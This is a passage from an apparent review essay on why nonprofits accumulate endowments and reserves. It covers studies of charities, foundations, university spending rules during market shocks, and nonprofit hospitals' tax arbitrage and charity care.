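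The reliability of the accounts is doubtful. In 16,796 of the returns, about two fifths of the total, the charity reported gifts but no fundraising costs, without a legitimate reason for the omission. Weak charities may understate these costs to look efficient, which would make rich ones look wasteful by comparison. Core and colleagues analysed the suspicious returns separately and found the same relationship in both groups.

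The most useful check in the published article repeats the tests on 16,381 returns from 1998 to 2001, counting only assets that donors had not restricted. The gap in program spending widened to 3.34 points, and the gap in chief executives' pay to about 15 percent. If donors' restrictions had caused the whole pattern, these gaps should have disappeared. The larger gaps suggest that boards' own choices matter, although the sample is smaller and covers different years. Leaving out hospitals changed little, except that the difference in the pay of officers and directors was no longer statistically clear.

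All of this evidence is at least 25 years old. It covers a period when share prices rose for years, which enlarged the endowments of charities that held many shares, whatever their managers intended. The new rules on executive pay took effect only near the end of that period, and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, began a wide investigation of charity pay in 2004. The pay gap may well be smaller now, but the rules did not require charities to hold less wealth.

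### After the last donor dies

Core and colleagues could only compare rich charities with poorer ones. Grant-making foundations allow a sharper test, because many have a single donor who oversees them until death. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, a 2021 article by the legal scholar Brian Galle, examines what happens after that donor dies. Galle used a directory of large American foundations that shows which of each foundation's donors are alive, with data for 1960 to 1992 and for 1998. He compared each foundation when it had one living donor with the same foundation when it had none, adjusting for its age, the year and trends in its state. Donors die at more or less random times, so a sudden change after a death is unlikely to come from a slow shift in the foundation's size or mission.

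Overhead, the share of spending that goes to administration instead of grants, averaged 16.5 percent. It rose by about 12 percent, or 2 percentage points, when the last donor died. Grants averaged 9.1 percent of assets and fell by about 7 percent, or 0.6 percentage points. A foundation with $100 million would give about $630,000 less in grants each year and spend roughly $200,000 more on administration. Overhead would rise if grants fell and administrative spending stayed the same, so Galle also checked administrative spending itself, which was about 14 percent lower while a donor was alive.

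The finding on overhead is firmer than the one on grants. When Galle used a smaller set of foundations with fuller financial data, the effect on overhead nearly doubled, to 23 percent, but the effect on grants was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. He also checked for a change when foundations went from two living donors to one, and found none. That check is limited, because its estimate for overhead is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as 12 percent.

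The fall in grants might have other causes. Foundations paid out most in the last few years before the final donor's death, perhaps because she wanted to see projects finished, so some of the decline may be a return to normal. A bequest from her would also raise the foundation's assets before its grants could catch up. Galle could not adjust for assets in this calculation, because the payout rate is itself grants divided by assets. He also considered that a living donor might spend freely because she can always give more, but he argued that she should then spend less as she nears death, and the opposite happened.

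Galle's results matter for Muermann and Smetters' argument that donors may want a large endowment. Among these foundations, living donors seem to have wanted faster spending than the managers who succeeded them. The managers kept reducing payouts until the average reached the 5 percent minimum that US law sets for foundations, although Galle says he cannot prove that their own interests caused the later decline. A donor's preference for faster spending also does not show what would be best for the public.

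### Taking money out and keeping it in

People who control a nonprofit can benefit from its surplus by taking it out of the organization or by keeping it there. Economists have written more about taking it out. In 1973 Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch modelled the nonprofit hospital as a cooperative that its doctors run for their own benefit. In the United States, a patient often pays the hospital and the doctor separately. Suppose a patient will pay $10,000 in total for an operation that costs the hospital $6,000. If the hospital charges $7,000, it makes a surplus of $1,000 and the doctor can charge $3,000. If it charges $6,000, it has no surplus and the doctor can charge $4,000. Doctors who control the hospital will prefer the lower charge, because the surplus then reaches them without the hospital breaking the non-distribution constraint. They will also want the hospital to buy equipment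 that makes their own work more profitable.

Edward Glaeser, the economist who edited the book containing Fisman and Hubbard's chapter, argued that elite staff such as professors, doctors and curators can come to dominate a nonprofit, especially one rich enough not to depend heavily on customers or donors. They may use that control to get lighter teaching, more research or a more distinguished collection rather than higher pay.

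Theories of this kind explain where a surplus goes better than they explain a large endowment. If the staff controlled a nonprofit completely and cared only about present benefits, they would leave little to invest. A large endowment suggests either that staff control is limited or that the people in charge value security more than immediate rewards. Core and colleagues' figures fit the second possibility fairly well. Most of the excess remains for years, and the museum's extra $354,000 of spending outside its programs is about 0.6 percent of its $62 million excess. However, their measure of pay includes housing and cars but not job security or a light workload, so it omits much of what Glaeser had in mind.

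Galle gives reasons why managers might prefer to keep the money. A foundation job is steady and pleasant, and a manager's reputation is hard to replace, so she has reason to avoid risks. In one survey, foundation managers favoured accumulation because it was visible, much as Hansmann had suspected of university trustees. Galle accepts that many managers chose the work because they share their donors' goals, but even they can find it easier to protect an endowment than to spend it well.

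Outside scrutiny seems to restrain people from taking money out of nonprofits. Earlier research by Galle and David Walker found that when a university president appeared on a published list of the ten highest paid, donations to the university fell and the president's pay grew more slowly. In another study, Galle found that overhead and executive pay at private foundations fell by 5 to 10 percent after states gave donors the right to sue, although the states usually changed other rules at the same time. Salaries appear on tax returns, where outsiders can compare them, but there is no such record of the grants a foundation never made, and nobody can say who would have received them.

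### What an endowment does for the mission, and for its advisers

An endowment may also help a charity do its work better. Lo, Matveyev and Zeume (2025), in *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*, examined the tax filings of 374,351 American nonprofits from 2008 to 2020, a far larger and more recent sample than Core and colleagues had. Nonprofits with endowments expanded their spending on the mission more effectively, and they chose investments that offset some of the risk in their other income. Fisman and Hubbard thought a reserve should serve this purpose, and it resembles the hedge that Merton recommended.

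This is consistent with Core and colleagues' findings because the comparisons differ. Lo and colleagues compared nonprofits that had endowments with nonprofits that had none, while Core and colleagues studied what happens when an endowment is much larger than usual. The first year or two of reserves could protect a charity's programs well and the tenth year add almost nothing. Donors may also prefer to endow charities that are already growing, in which case the endowment would partly result from success.

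Most endowments earned less than passive benchmarks, which track the market. Small funds that charities managed themselves did worst. According to *Investment Returns of Nonprofit Endowments*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a paper it issued, average returns rise steeply with size among the smallest funds and then level off. If the museum's $80 million earned one percentage point less than the market, the museum would earn $800,000 less a year, more than twice its extra spending on administration and fundraising.

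Some of the money goes to outside advisers. Endowments that paid higher advisory fees had higher returns before fees but lower returns after them, so Lo and colleagues suspect these endowments were overpaying. An adviser who charges a percentage of the fund earns more the longer the charity keeps the money invested, so advisers gain from accumulation even when the charity's managers take nothing. Endowments did better at nonprofits with stronger governance, lower discretionary spending or an outside firm acting as chief investment officer. These are correlations, though, and careful boards may simply be better at both governance and investing. The bureau circulated the paper before peer review.

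## Spending rules, the prudence standard and behaviour in market shocks

A large endowment's growth depends far more on how much the board withdraws each year than on salaries and advisers' fees, which take only a small part of it. Most American universities set the annual withdrawal with a formula called a spending rule. Because a board adopts its rule before it knows what the market will do, researchers can compare what the rule required with what the university actually paid out after a good or bad year.

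### The formulas

E is again the endowment's value at the start of a year and P the year's payout. The policy payout rate, s, is the percentage in the rule, often 5. The main formulas are:

- Fixed percentage: P = s × E
- Moving average: P = s × the average of E for this year and the two years before
- Hybrid (one common version): P = ½ × the moving-average amount + ½ × last year's P × (1 + inflation)
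- Inflation-linked: P = last year's P × (1 + inflation)

According to *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (Rosen and Sappington, 2016), roughly 75 percent of endowments claim to follow a moving average, and almost 90 percent of universities use a fixed percentage, a moving average or a hybrid. The remaining universities raise last year's payout by a set percentage, spend a share of their dividends and interest, or decide afresh each year. Hybrids often measure inflation with an index of colleges' own costs. Yale's old formula was a hybrid that gave 70 percent of the weight to the previous year's spending.

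*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, a 2010 working paper by Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (revised 2012, published 2014), illustrates the moving average with an endowment that starts years 1 to 4 at $70 million, $80 million, $90 million and $100 million. It loses $20 million during year 4 and stays at $80 million. In year 3 the university pays out 5 percent of the average of 70, 80 and 90, which is $4 million. The table follows the example through the loss and adds the other formulas for comparison, assuming 3 percent inflation and, for the two formulas that depend on the previous payout, a payout of $4 million in year 3.

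| Year | Endowment at start ($ million) | Moving average: payout | Moving average: payout rate | Fixed 5 percent: payout | Hybrid: payout | Inflation-linked: payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 4.0 | 4.4% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.5 | 4.5% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 4.5 | 5.6% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 80 | 4.3 | 5.4% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The moving average keeps the payout at $4.5 million in year 5, because the average of 90, 100 and 80 is still 90. But the endowment is now worth only $80 million, so the payout rate rises from 4.5 to 5.6 percent. A university that follows this rule will report a higher payout rate after a crash without deciding to spend more. A long boom keeps the rate below 5 percent. If an endowment grows by 8 percent a year, 5 percent of its three-year average is 4.6 percent of its current value.

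Under a fixed-percentage rule, the university would have to cut its payout by a fifth in one year. The inflation-linked formula protects the budget best, but it doesn't adjust to the endowment's value. If the endowment stayed at $80 million for another twenty years, the payout would reach almost 10 percent of it.

The example also shows why a payout rate alone is a poor guide to hoarding. If the university paid out 5.2 percent in year 5, the rate would be higher than the previous year's 4.5 percent, but the payout would be $4.16 million, about $340,000 less than the rule required. Brown and colleagues call this a reduction because they measure payouts against the rule.

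### What the law allows

State law governs how much an American charity may draw from its endowment, and most states have copied their law from model acts written by a national commission of lawyers. The Uniform Management of Institutional Funds Act of 1972 allowed charities to spend investment gains as well as dividends and interest. The spending had to be prudent, and a charity could not spend gains if doing so would take the fund below its historic dollar value, which was the total donors had contributed, with no adjustment for inflation or market changes.

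After a crash, the limit was therefore most likely to restrict spending from the newest gifts. Suppose a university received $10 million in 1980 and the fund was worth $40 million in 2002. The law protected only the original $10 million, although inflation had greatly reduced what that sum could buy. If the university had instead received the $10 million in 1999 and the fund had fallen to $9 million by 2002, the fund would have been what lawyers call underwater. The university would have had no gains to spend and could have used only dividends and interest.

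In 2006 the commission replaced the act with the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA). Brown and colleagues report that 43 states had adopted it by 2012. The new act dropped the historic dollar value. A charity may now spend or accumulate as much of an endowment fund as it considers prudent, given the fund's purposes and intended duration. The board must consider seven factors where relevant: the duration and preservation of the fund, the purposes of the charity and the fund, general economic conditions, inflation or deflation, the expected total return, the charity's other resources, and its investment policy.

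An optional clause in the act, which some states adopted, presumes that spending is imprudent if it exceeds 7 percent of a fund's value averaged over at least three years. The board can rebut the presumption by showing good reasons. In year 5 of the example, 7 percent of the average is $6.3 million, so the university could pay out 40 percent more than its rule required before the presumption applied.

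UPMIFA sets no corresponding minimum, so a board that spent 1 percent of its endowment would face no presumption of imprudence. In principle the duty of prudence also covers a decision to accumulate, and an attorney general could challenge a payout as too low, but would have little to gain by it. Overspending is the greater legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will usually advise the board to spend less. Congress has set a minimum for private foundations but not for universities, reasoning that a charity with its own staff and services needs more freedom over its money.

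### What donors' restrictions bind

Universities often answer demands for more spending by pointing out that donors have restricted their gifts. A donor can restrict how much of a gift the university spends or what it spends the money on. Under UPMIFA, an instruction to spend "only income" or to preserve the principal makes the gift a permanent endowment, but the board can still spend a prudent amount each year unless the donor specifically sets a tighter limit. None of these limits applies to quasi-endowment.

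Donors' restrictions on how a gift is used have more force. The Robertson family sued Princeton in 2002, claiming the university had spent a 1961 gift for training graduate students for government careers on other things. The two sides settled in 2008. In *Scarcity amidst wealth*, a study of elite endowments after the 2008 crash, Conti-Brown uses Princeton as the example of a donor's lawsuit but also writes of the "illusion" of donor restrictions.

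A restriction has little practical effect if the university would have paid for the same thing anyway. Suppose a university spends $50 million a year on scholarships, of which $30 million comes from restricted endowment funds and $20 million from tuition. If it draws another $5 million from the scholarship funds, it can use $5 million of tuition income to keep a laboratory open. It can repeat this until the restricted funds pay for every scholarship it wants to give. Bulman (2025), in *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, cites a 2018 survey in which institutions allocated 49 percent of their endowment income to financial aid, 16 percent to academic programs, 10 percent to faculty and 7 percent to campus operations, all of which universities pay for every year. A restriction has more effect when the university would not otherwise pay for its purpose,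 such as teaching a subject that no student wants to study.

Donors' restrictions are a good reason why a university cannot spend its whole endowment in an emergency, but a weaker reason for refusing to raise the payout from 5 to 7 percent for a few years.

### Payouts after losses and gains

If universities used their endowments to smooth spending, as Tobin proposed, their payouts would respond slowly and equally to gains and losses. If they treated endowments as a reserve, they would draw more when other income fell. Brown and colleagues tested both ideas on about 200 American doctoral universities, using data from 1987 to 2009. Their payout data begin in 1993.

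The researchers measured an endowment shock as the year's investment gain or loss divided by the university's annual budget. If a university with a $250 million budget loses 5 percent on a $500 million endowment, the loss is $25 million, or 10 percent of its budget. The researchers compared public universities with other public ones in the same state and year, and private universities with private ones, after allowing for each university's usual behaviour. This means a recession that affected all of them equally could not produce the result.

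A 10 percent investment loss was associated with a payout about 8 percent lower in the same year, while a gain of the same size had no clear effect. A moving-average rule should have produced no change, since it sets the payout from endowment values at the start of the year. In a version with stricter comparisons, the payout fell by 10.8 percent after a loss and rose by about 3 percent after a gain. If universities had treated gains and losses alike, a difference at least this large would have arisen by chance six to nine times in a hundred, so these calculations give only moderately strong evidence that they treated losses differently.

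The evidence is better for 69 universities whose exact rules the researchers knew. From 2000 to 2009, after an endowment loss equal to 10 percent of the budget, these universities paid out 0.47 to 0.57 percent of the endowment less than their rules required. For a $500 million endowment, that is $2.4 million to $2.9 million out of a normal payout of around $25 million. After gains, they roughly followed their rules.

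Brown and colleagues tested whether the law had forced the cuts. They estimated how much of each university's recent gifts would have been underwater and adjusted for the spending this would have prevented, but the result barely changed. They also found no reliable evidence that universities drew more from their endowments when government funding fell, as the reserve theory implies they would.

The researchers concluded that the pattern fits endowment hoarding, which means keeping an endowment large as an end in itself. To examine the motive, they compared each endowment with its value when the university's current president took office. A president whose endowment is close to that value may worry about leaving it smaller than she found it. In the 12 percent of cases where the endowment was within 10 percent of its starting value, a loss worth 10 percent of the budget cut the payout rate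 by about 0.46 percentage points. They found no clear response in the other cases. Brown and colleagues' 2014 article also reports that the response was concentrated among endowments near their starting value.

This is the most interesting result in the study, but it comes from few cases. Of the roughly 2,000 annual observations, around 240 were near the starting value, and only some of those had losses. A university whose endowment has not grown in several years may also have weak fundraising or poor investments, which would give it other reasons to be careful. The researchers adjusted for the president's years in office and for how far the endowment had grown. They had no direct evidence of what presidents were thinking, although more than three quarters of endowments had the president, the chief financial officer or both on the investment committee.

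### The effect on staff

In the 2012 revision, an endowment loss equal to 10 percent of the budget was associated with 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track professors in the same year and a further 6.1 percent fewer in the next, compared with similar universities. Support staff fell by 6.5 percent and maintenance staff by 4.3 percent in the year of the loss, but the number of administrators did not fall. Universities whose endowments were near their value when the president took office cut professors by 7.6 percent in the first year, compared with 3.4 percent at other universities.

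The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful because accounts of the research differ. A summary quoted in PJ Media's blog post *I Think We Need an Excess Endowments Tax* gives a 4.9 percent fall in the number of professors in the year after the shock. The University of Illinois News Bureau, describing the 2010 version, reported that universities whose endowments held up while others lost money hired more professors the following year. The 2012 revision found no change in faculty numbers after endowment gains. In all of these accounts, the cuts fell on faculty and support staff, not administrators.

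The 2012 figures are also too large for lower payouts alone to explain. Suppose a university has a $100 million budget and an endowment of the same size, which is close to the sample average. A 10 percent loss on the endowment would reduce its payout by less than $1 million a year, including the cut below what its spending rule prescribes. Salaries and benefits made up 58 percent of the average budget. Professors were about a quarter of the staff, and support workers were nearly half. Even if a professor cost no more than a secretary, the staff cuts would save more than $3 million a year. Universities may have cut staff because they expected further losses, or gifts and other income may have fallen at the same time as the endowment.

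### What counts as a shock

Rosen and Sappington object that Brown and colleagues counted investment returns as shocks even when they were expected. By this measure, a college that keeps its whole endowment in a bank deposit paying 3 percent a year has a positive shock every year, although it knew the return in advance. Comparing each university's returns with its own average reduces the problem, but assumes that in 1993 the university could already take account of its returns up to 2009.

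They also point out that gains and losses in the data are not comparable. Endowments usually make money, so 75 percent of the observations count as positive shocks. The typical university lost money in only four of the 23 years, during the crashes of 2001–2002 and 2008–2009. Nearly all the negative shocks are therefore severe, while the positive ones range from trivial to very large. If universities ignored small changes and reacted quickly to big ones in either direction, this method could make them appear to react only to losses.

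Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its values in the previous two years and the type of institution, and treated the gap between the predicted and actual values as the shock. Their data covered 778 institutions, including colleges that do not grant doctorates, and their main calculation used 557 of them. An unexpected change of 10 percent in the endowment had no clear effect on the payout that year, but the next year's payout changed by about 13 percent. The response was almost identical for gains and losses. In the study, published in 2019, they argued that the burden of proof now falls on those who accuse universities of hoarding.

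Their criticism of the earlier measure is persuasive, but their own estimates are hard to interpret. They estimate that a 10 percent change in the endowment changes the next payout by about 13 percent, when under a three-year average it should change by about 3 percent. This may be partly because they predict the endowment's total value, so an unexpected large gift counts as a positive shock even if nothing happened in the market. The true effect could also be anywhere from almost nothing to about 26 percent. When they allowed for shocks two and three years earlier, a 10 percent loss reduced the payout by about 26 percent and a 10 percent gain raised it by about 20 percent. Hoarding would produce a difference in that direction, but this one could easily be due to chance.

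Rosen and Sappington also applied Brown and colleagues' measure of shocks to their own larger sample and could not show that universities responded differently to gains and losses. Unlike the original, their test included smaller colleges and compared institutions across the whole country rather than within the same state and type. Small colleges may simply follow their rules more closely. Rosen and Sappington did not repeat the earlier study's strongest test, which used universities whose rules were known and so doesn't depend on what the university expected.

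Together, the two studies indicate that some large research universities paid out less than their own rules required in severe downturns, though this finding doesn't extend to American colleges in general. It is unclear whether these universities would have paid out more than required after equally extreme gains, because such gains were rare. Neither study found universities drawing extra money from their endowments in a bad year, which is what a reserve would be for.

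A university that responds equally to gains and losses could still be accumulating too much. The test of hoarding measures departures from a university's spending rule, but the university also chooses the percentage in that rule. From 1986 to 2009, the average endowment in Brown and colleagues' sample grew by 8.7 percent a year, while the average budget grew by 6.4 percent.

### The crash of 2008

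Endowments fell sharply in 2008. That November, Harvard Magazine's *University Endowments* (2008) reported that the University of Virginia's investments had fallen by 9 to 11 percent, or some $600 million, by the end of September, and perhaps by as much as another 20 percent in October. The University of Texas System had lost $1.6 billion in September alone. By November, universities were already announcing spending cuts.

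Conti-Brown (2011), *Scarcity Amidst Wealth*, studied five elite universities during the 2008 financial crisis and concluded that they had not used their endowments to avoid disrupting their budgets. Elite endowments lost about 30 percent of their value, but the universities still had billions of dollars. Conti-Brown argues that universities value a large endowment as a symbol of prestige and a way to compete with one another, so they try hard not to sell its assets, even when they need the money most.

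*Size Matters* (Mitchell, 2010), a review of an early version of the paper by Brown and colleagues, gives an example from Williams College in Massachusetts. The college's president compared the endowment with its recent size instead of asking whether it was enough for the college's needs. This resembles the comparison that Brown and colleagues suspected presidents of making. But one president's statement is weak evidence, and many people would describe a loss that way.

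Another explanation is that universities could not easily sell their investments. *Educational Endowments and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a study of six New England schools, describes how wealthy colleges had put a growing share of their money into risky assets that are hard to sell. Administrators then cited investment losses to justify deep budget cuts. According to the NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), Brown and colleagues' 2010 version also found larger cuts in faculty and secretaries where more of the endowment was in hard-to-sell assets.

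Conti-Brown replies that these assets were probably a minority of each elite university's endowment. If 40 percent of an endowment is hard to sell, a payout of 5 percent takes only about 8 percent of the rest. That should be manageable in most years, but private equity funds can also demand money the university has promised them, and may do so when share prices are low. Difficulty in selling probably explains some of the caution, but it explains less well why payouts would depend on the endowment's value when the president took office.

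Universities may also hesitate to sell investments when prices are low, and Hansmann allowed that this may have been true of Yale's trustees in the 1970s. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* reports research finding that endowments put money into markets after crises and sell risky assets before them. Doing this well benefits later students, but it means holding on to money in the years when current students and staff need it. A university that wants to invest after a crisis and also support current students and staff through it needs a larger endowment than one that wants only a reserve.

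### The pandemic and the evidence since

In 2020 many people asked why rich universities did not use their endowments to cover losses from the pandemic. Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, said it was a mistake to regard endowments as "savings accounts" or "rainy day funds", according to an article reposted in Middlebury's *Further Readings*. Princeton ordinarily spent around 5 percent of its endowment a year. He said the university would spend more than 6 percent that year, but that this rate "is not sustainable".

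A payout rate of 6 percent may be too high to sustain permanently, but an emergency is temporary. Paying out 6 percent instead of 5 for two years would cost about 2 percent of the endowment, which one ordinary year of investment returns could replace. We also can't tell from a payout rate above 6 percent how much of the increase Princeton chose, since a moving-average rule raises the rate automatically when an endowment falls.

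Bulman studied a longer period, from 2003 to 2023, at 201 private colleges and research universities. He compared institutions of similar rank that had earned different investment returns. The top 25 liberal arts colleges, for example, earned average returns ranging from 5 to 12 percent a year. Colleges at first kept nearly all of their investment returns in the endowment, then raised spending in later years. When an endowment doubled, the college's yearly spending on core operations rose by about 23 percent, or $15,000 per student.

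The increase is close to what a normal spending rule would produce. The average endowment in the sample was $298,000 per student in 2023, and 4 to 5 percent of that is about $12,000 to $15,000. The match is only approximate because it compares one year's average endowment with an estimate from the whole period. It suggests that colleges generally spend the extra money their rules allow rather than add it back to the endowment. Much of the accumulation happens because the rules let colleges spend only 4 or 5 percent of the endowment a year.

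Bulman also found that the colleges spent more on teaching, student services and administration but did not enrol more students. About 17 percent of the extra spending went to financial aid, which higher listed prices largely cancelled out. The richer colleges became more selective and rose in the national rankings, which are partly based on spending per student. These results fit Conti-Brown's account of endowments as a source of prestige fairly well, even at colleges that obey their spending rules.

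## Nonprofit hospitals, their reserves and their charity care

Colleges build their endowments from gifts and investment returns, but a hospital's reserve comes mostly from patients' bills. Gifts to American nonprofit hospitals in the mid-1990s amounted to less than 0.5 percent of patient revenue (Gentry and Penrod 2000, *The Tax Benefits of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*). Donors' restrictions therefore explain little of what hospitals keep. In 2007, restricted funds made up less than 5 percent of hospitals' net assets (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody 2017, *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*).

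Nonprofit hospitals also compete with companies that have shareholders. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Federal Tax Benefits for Nonprofit Hospitals* counts 2,987 nonprofits among the country's 5,129 community hospitals. Governments or investors own the rest. A nonprofit and an investor-owned hospital in the same city may bill the same insurers, so researchers can compare how organizations with and without owners behave when they face similar risks. Nonprofit hospitals hold more cash than for-profit ones, but like other nonprofits they also have a greater need for reserves.

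The usual measure of a hospital's reserve is days cash on hand. *Most Nonprofit Hospitals and Health Systems Analyzed Had Adequate or Strong Days*, from the health policy research group KFF, defines this as the number of days a hospital could cover its cash expenses from available reserves. A hospital that spends $1 million a day and has $200 million available has 200 days. The median health charity in Core and colleagues' data had about 88 days.

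Charity care is free or discounted treatment for patients who cannot afford to pay. Bad debt is money that a hospital bills but never collects. Hospitals differ in how they distinguish the two, so researchers often add them together and call the total uncompensated care.

### What the tax exemption requires

In 1956 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) required tax-exempt hospitals to treat people who could not pay, as far as their finances allowed. In 1969 it replaced that requirement with the community benefit standard, under which a hospital can qualify by promoting the health of its community. The IRS looks for an emergency room open to everyone, a board drawn from the community, a medical staff open to qualified doctors, and care for patients on public insurance. Spending a surplus on better facilities and care, or on training and research, also counts in a hospital's favour. Building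 a new wing therefore helps to justify the exemption, and the standard does not penalise a hospital for keeping the money invested.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added procedural duties. A nonprofit hospital must assess its community's health needs every three years and publish a financial assistance policy. It may not charge patients who qualify for assistance more than it generally bills insured patients, and it must try to find out whether a patient qualifies before it uses harsh collection methods. But each hospital decides who qualifies. Tradeoffs' *How Much Free Care Do Hospitals Provide* (2021) notes that there is no formal minimum amount of charity care.

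*Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care*, a March 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, cites an estimate that tax exemption was worth $37.4 billion to nonprofit hospitals in 2021, including $17 billion in federal benefits and $20.4 billion in state and local ones. The Congressional Research Service also cites a study that put their charity care that year at $15.7 billion. The exemption also favours hospitals that save. Gentry and Penrod estimated that exemption from income taxes was worth $4.6 billion to nonprofit hospitals in 1995, of which $1.4 billion came from untaxed investment income, mostly at hospitals with large endowments.

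### Borrowing to build and keeping the investments

State authorities can issue bonds on behalf of a nonprofit hospital, and investors accept a lower rate on them because they pay no federal income tax on the interest. Gentry and Penrod give yields of 5.29 percent on highly rated tax-exempt bonds and 6.68 percent on US Treasury bonds of the same length.

Suppose the hospital with $200 million in reserve wants a $100 million building. If it pays from its reserve, it has 100 days of cash left and no debt. If it borrows the $100 million at 5.29 percent, it pays $5.29 million a year in interest, but the $100 million it did not spend can earn $6.68 million a year in Treasury bonds, untaxed. By borrowing, the hospital gains $1.39 million a year and keeps its 200 days of cash. A for-profit hospital would gain nothing from the same plan, because it would borrow at the taxable rate and pay tax on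 its investment earnings.

Federal law forbids nonprofits from using the proceeds of tax-exempt bonds to buy higher-yielding securities directly. The hospital in the example complies because the borrowed money goes to the builder. The Congressional Budget Office calls this arrangement indirect tax arbitrage in *Tax Arbitrage by Colleges and Universities*.

Gentry (2002), in *Debt, investment and endowment accumulation*, used tax returns and a hospital survey for 1993 to 1996 to estimate how much tax-exempt debt hospitals could have avoided by spending their endowments. Hospitals owed $55.9 billion in tax-exempt debt in 1996 and could have avoided as much as $32.6 billion of it, or 58 percent. Hospitals with larger endowments had more tax-exempt debt for their size but no more taxable debt. This suggests a tax motive, because taxable debt should also have been higher if lenders had simply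 preferred rich hospitals. Among cash-rich hospitals, extra debt was associated with more growth in the endowment than in buildings and equipment.

The share seems to have risen since. Fierce Healthcare's *Large nonprofit hospitals taking full advantage of low-interest debt, untaxed investments* reports researchers' calculation that hospitals could have eliminated $134.2 billion of their $178.7 billion in debt, or 75 percent. The top 1 percent of hospitals could have repaid all their debt, the next 9 percent could have repaid 93 percent of theirs, and the remaining 90 percent could have repaid 39 percent. Brookings' *The governance costs of hospitals without owners* quotes the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee as saying in April 2026 that large nonprofit systems look "like hedge funds with hospital beds". That description fits the top tenth of hospitals much better than the rest.

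The researchers' estimate that hospitals make nearly $9.4 billion a year from this arbitrage is less convincing. They assumed a gain of 7 percentage points a year, based on how far American stock market returns had exceeded hospitals' borrowing costs since 2012. Most of that gain is compensation for the risk that shares will fall. At Gentry and Penrod's spread of 1.5 points, the gain on the same debt would be about $2 billion. Both estimates of avoidable debt are also upper limits, because they assume that a hospital needs no reserve.

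### Where the profits went

In *Nonprofit Hospitals*, a 2023 article in Health Affairs, Jenkins and Ho compared the accounts that 2,219 nonprofit hospitals filed with Medicare for 2012 and 2019. According to Healthcare Dive, the average hospital's operating profit rose from $43 million to $58.6 million and its cash reserves rose from $133.3 million to $224.3 million, while its charity care fell from $6.7 million to $6.4 million. The increase in cash would have paid for 14 years of charity care at the 2019 level. Hospitals whose profits grew more did not increase charity care by a statistically detectable amount.

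The Affordable Care Act may explain some of the fall. It extended insurance to millions of people from 2014, so fewer patients needed free treatment. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *As nonprofit hospitals’ cash reserves grew, charity care spending fell* reports that charity care rose at the 564 for-profit hospitals in the study over the same years. Cash also rose at the for-profit hospitals, so the absence of owners cannot be the only reason reserves grew. The American Hospital Association, which represents the industry, said the study used a "flawed, debunked methodology", according to 340B Report.

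Two studies examined what nonprofit hospitals do with windfalls. *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms* (Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram, 2015) looked at years in which hospitals' financial investments did unusually well or badly. For each extra dollar from those investments, hospitals spent 10 to 28 cents more on buildings and equipment, which is close to what earlier research had found for companies with shareholders. Executive pay, other salaries and perks did not change noticeably. By contrast, Core and colleagues found higher pay at charities with excess endowments, though their finding concerns lasting wealth rather than a windfall in one year. An earlier study by Mark Duggan, cited by Dranove and colleagues, found that private nonprofit hospitals added windfalls to their assets almost dollar for dollar.

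### Charity care by type of owner

Bai, Zare and colleagues (2021) used 2018 Medicare accounts to compare charity care at 4,663 hospitals. HealthLeaders also reports the share of hospitals that provided very little.

| Type of hospital | Number | Charity care per $100 of expenses, all hospitals together | Share of hospitals giving less than $1 per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1,024 | $4.1 | 54% |
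| For-profit | 930 | $3.8 | 43% |
| Nonprofit | 2,709 | $2.3 | 36% |

Nonprofits gave the least in total but were also the least likely to give almost nothing. The third column gives more weight to big hospitals, so the low nonprofit total probably reflects large institutions. The Lown Institute's *Are nonprofit hospitals contributing their fair share of financial assistance?* describes an earlier study that fits this reading. In that study, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals gave similar shares on average, but large for-profits gave more than large nonprofits, and very small nonprofits gave more than very small for-profits.

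Location also affects the comparison. Gentry and Penrod found that nearly half of all for-profit hospital beds in 1995 were in Texas, Florida and California. Texas and Florida have many uninsured residents and did not expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act. A hospital there will give more charity care than an equally generous one in Massachusetts, where nearly everyone has insurance.

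Charity care is only part of what nonprofit hospitals count as community benefit. The largest part is the gap between what Medicaid pays and what treating its patients costs, but for-profit hospitals bear that cost too. In 2019 the gap came to 2.51 percent of expenses at nonprofit hospitals and 2.53 percent at for-profit ones, according to Newswise's *Study Suggests Misalignment Between Tax Subsidies for Nonprofit Hospitals*.

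Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ more clearly in the services they offer. Research by Jill Horwitz, which Dranove and colleagues cite, found that nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to run services that lose money, such as trauma care, emergency psychiatry, and drug and alcohol treatment. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Exempt Hospitals and Charity Care* adds that for-profit hospitals often have no emergency department. The ratio of charity care to expenses does not include the value of having these services nearby.

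Whether nonprofit hospitals provide enough to justify their tax exemption therefore depends heavily on which benefits are counted. A 1994 study of California, described by Gentry and Penrod, found that between 20 and 80 percent of nonprofit hospitals provided benefits worth more than their exemption, depending on how benefits were defined. The industry prefers a broad definition. *Estimates of the Value of Federal Tax Exemptions and Community Benefits Provided* (2025), which the American Hospital Association commissioned from the accounting firm EY, compares forgone tax with all the community benefits of about 2,400 hospitals. A stricter test would count only the benefits a nonprofit provides beyond those a for-profit hospital in its place would provide.

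### What hospitals did after the 2008 crash

Dranove and colleagues used the crash to test whether nonprofit hospitals are "for-profits in disguise". A hospital that already charges the most profitable prices has no reason to change them when its investments lose value, but one that has been holding prices down for its patients' sake can raise them to recover the money. So if a hospital raises prices or cuts services after an investment loss, it must have been forgoing profit before.

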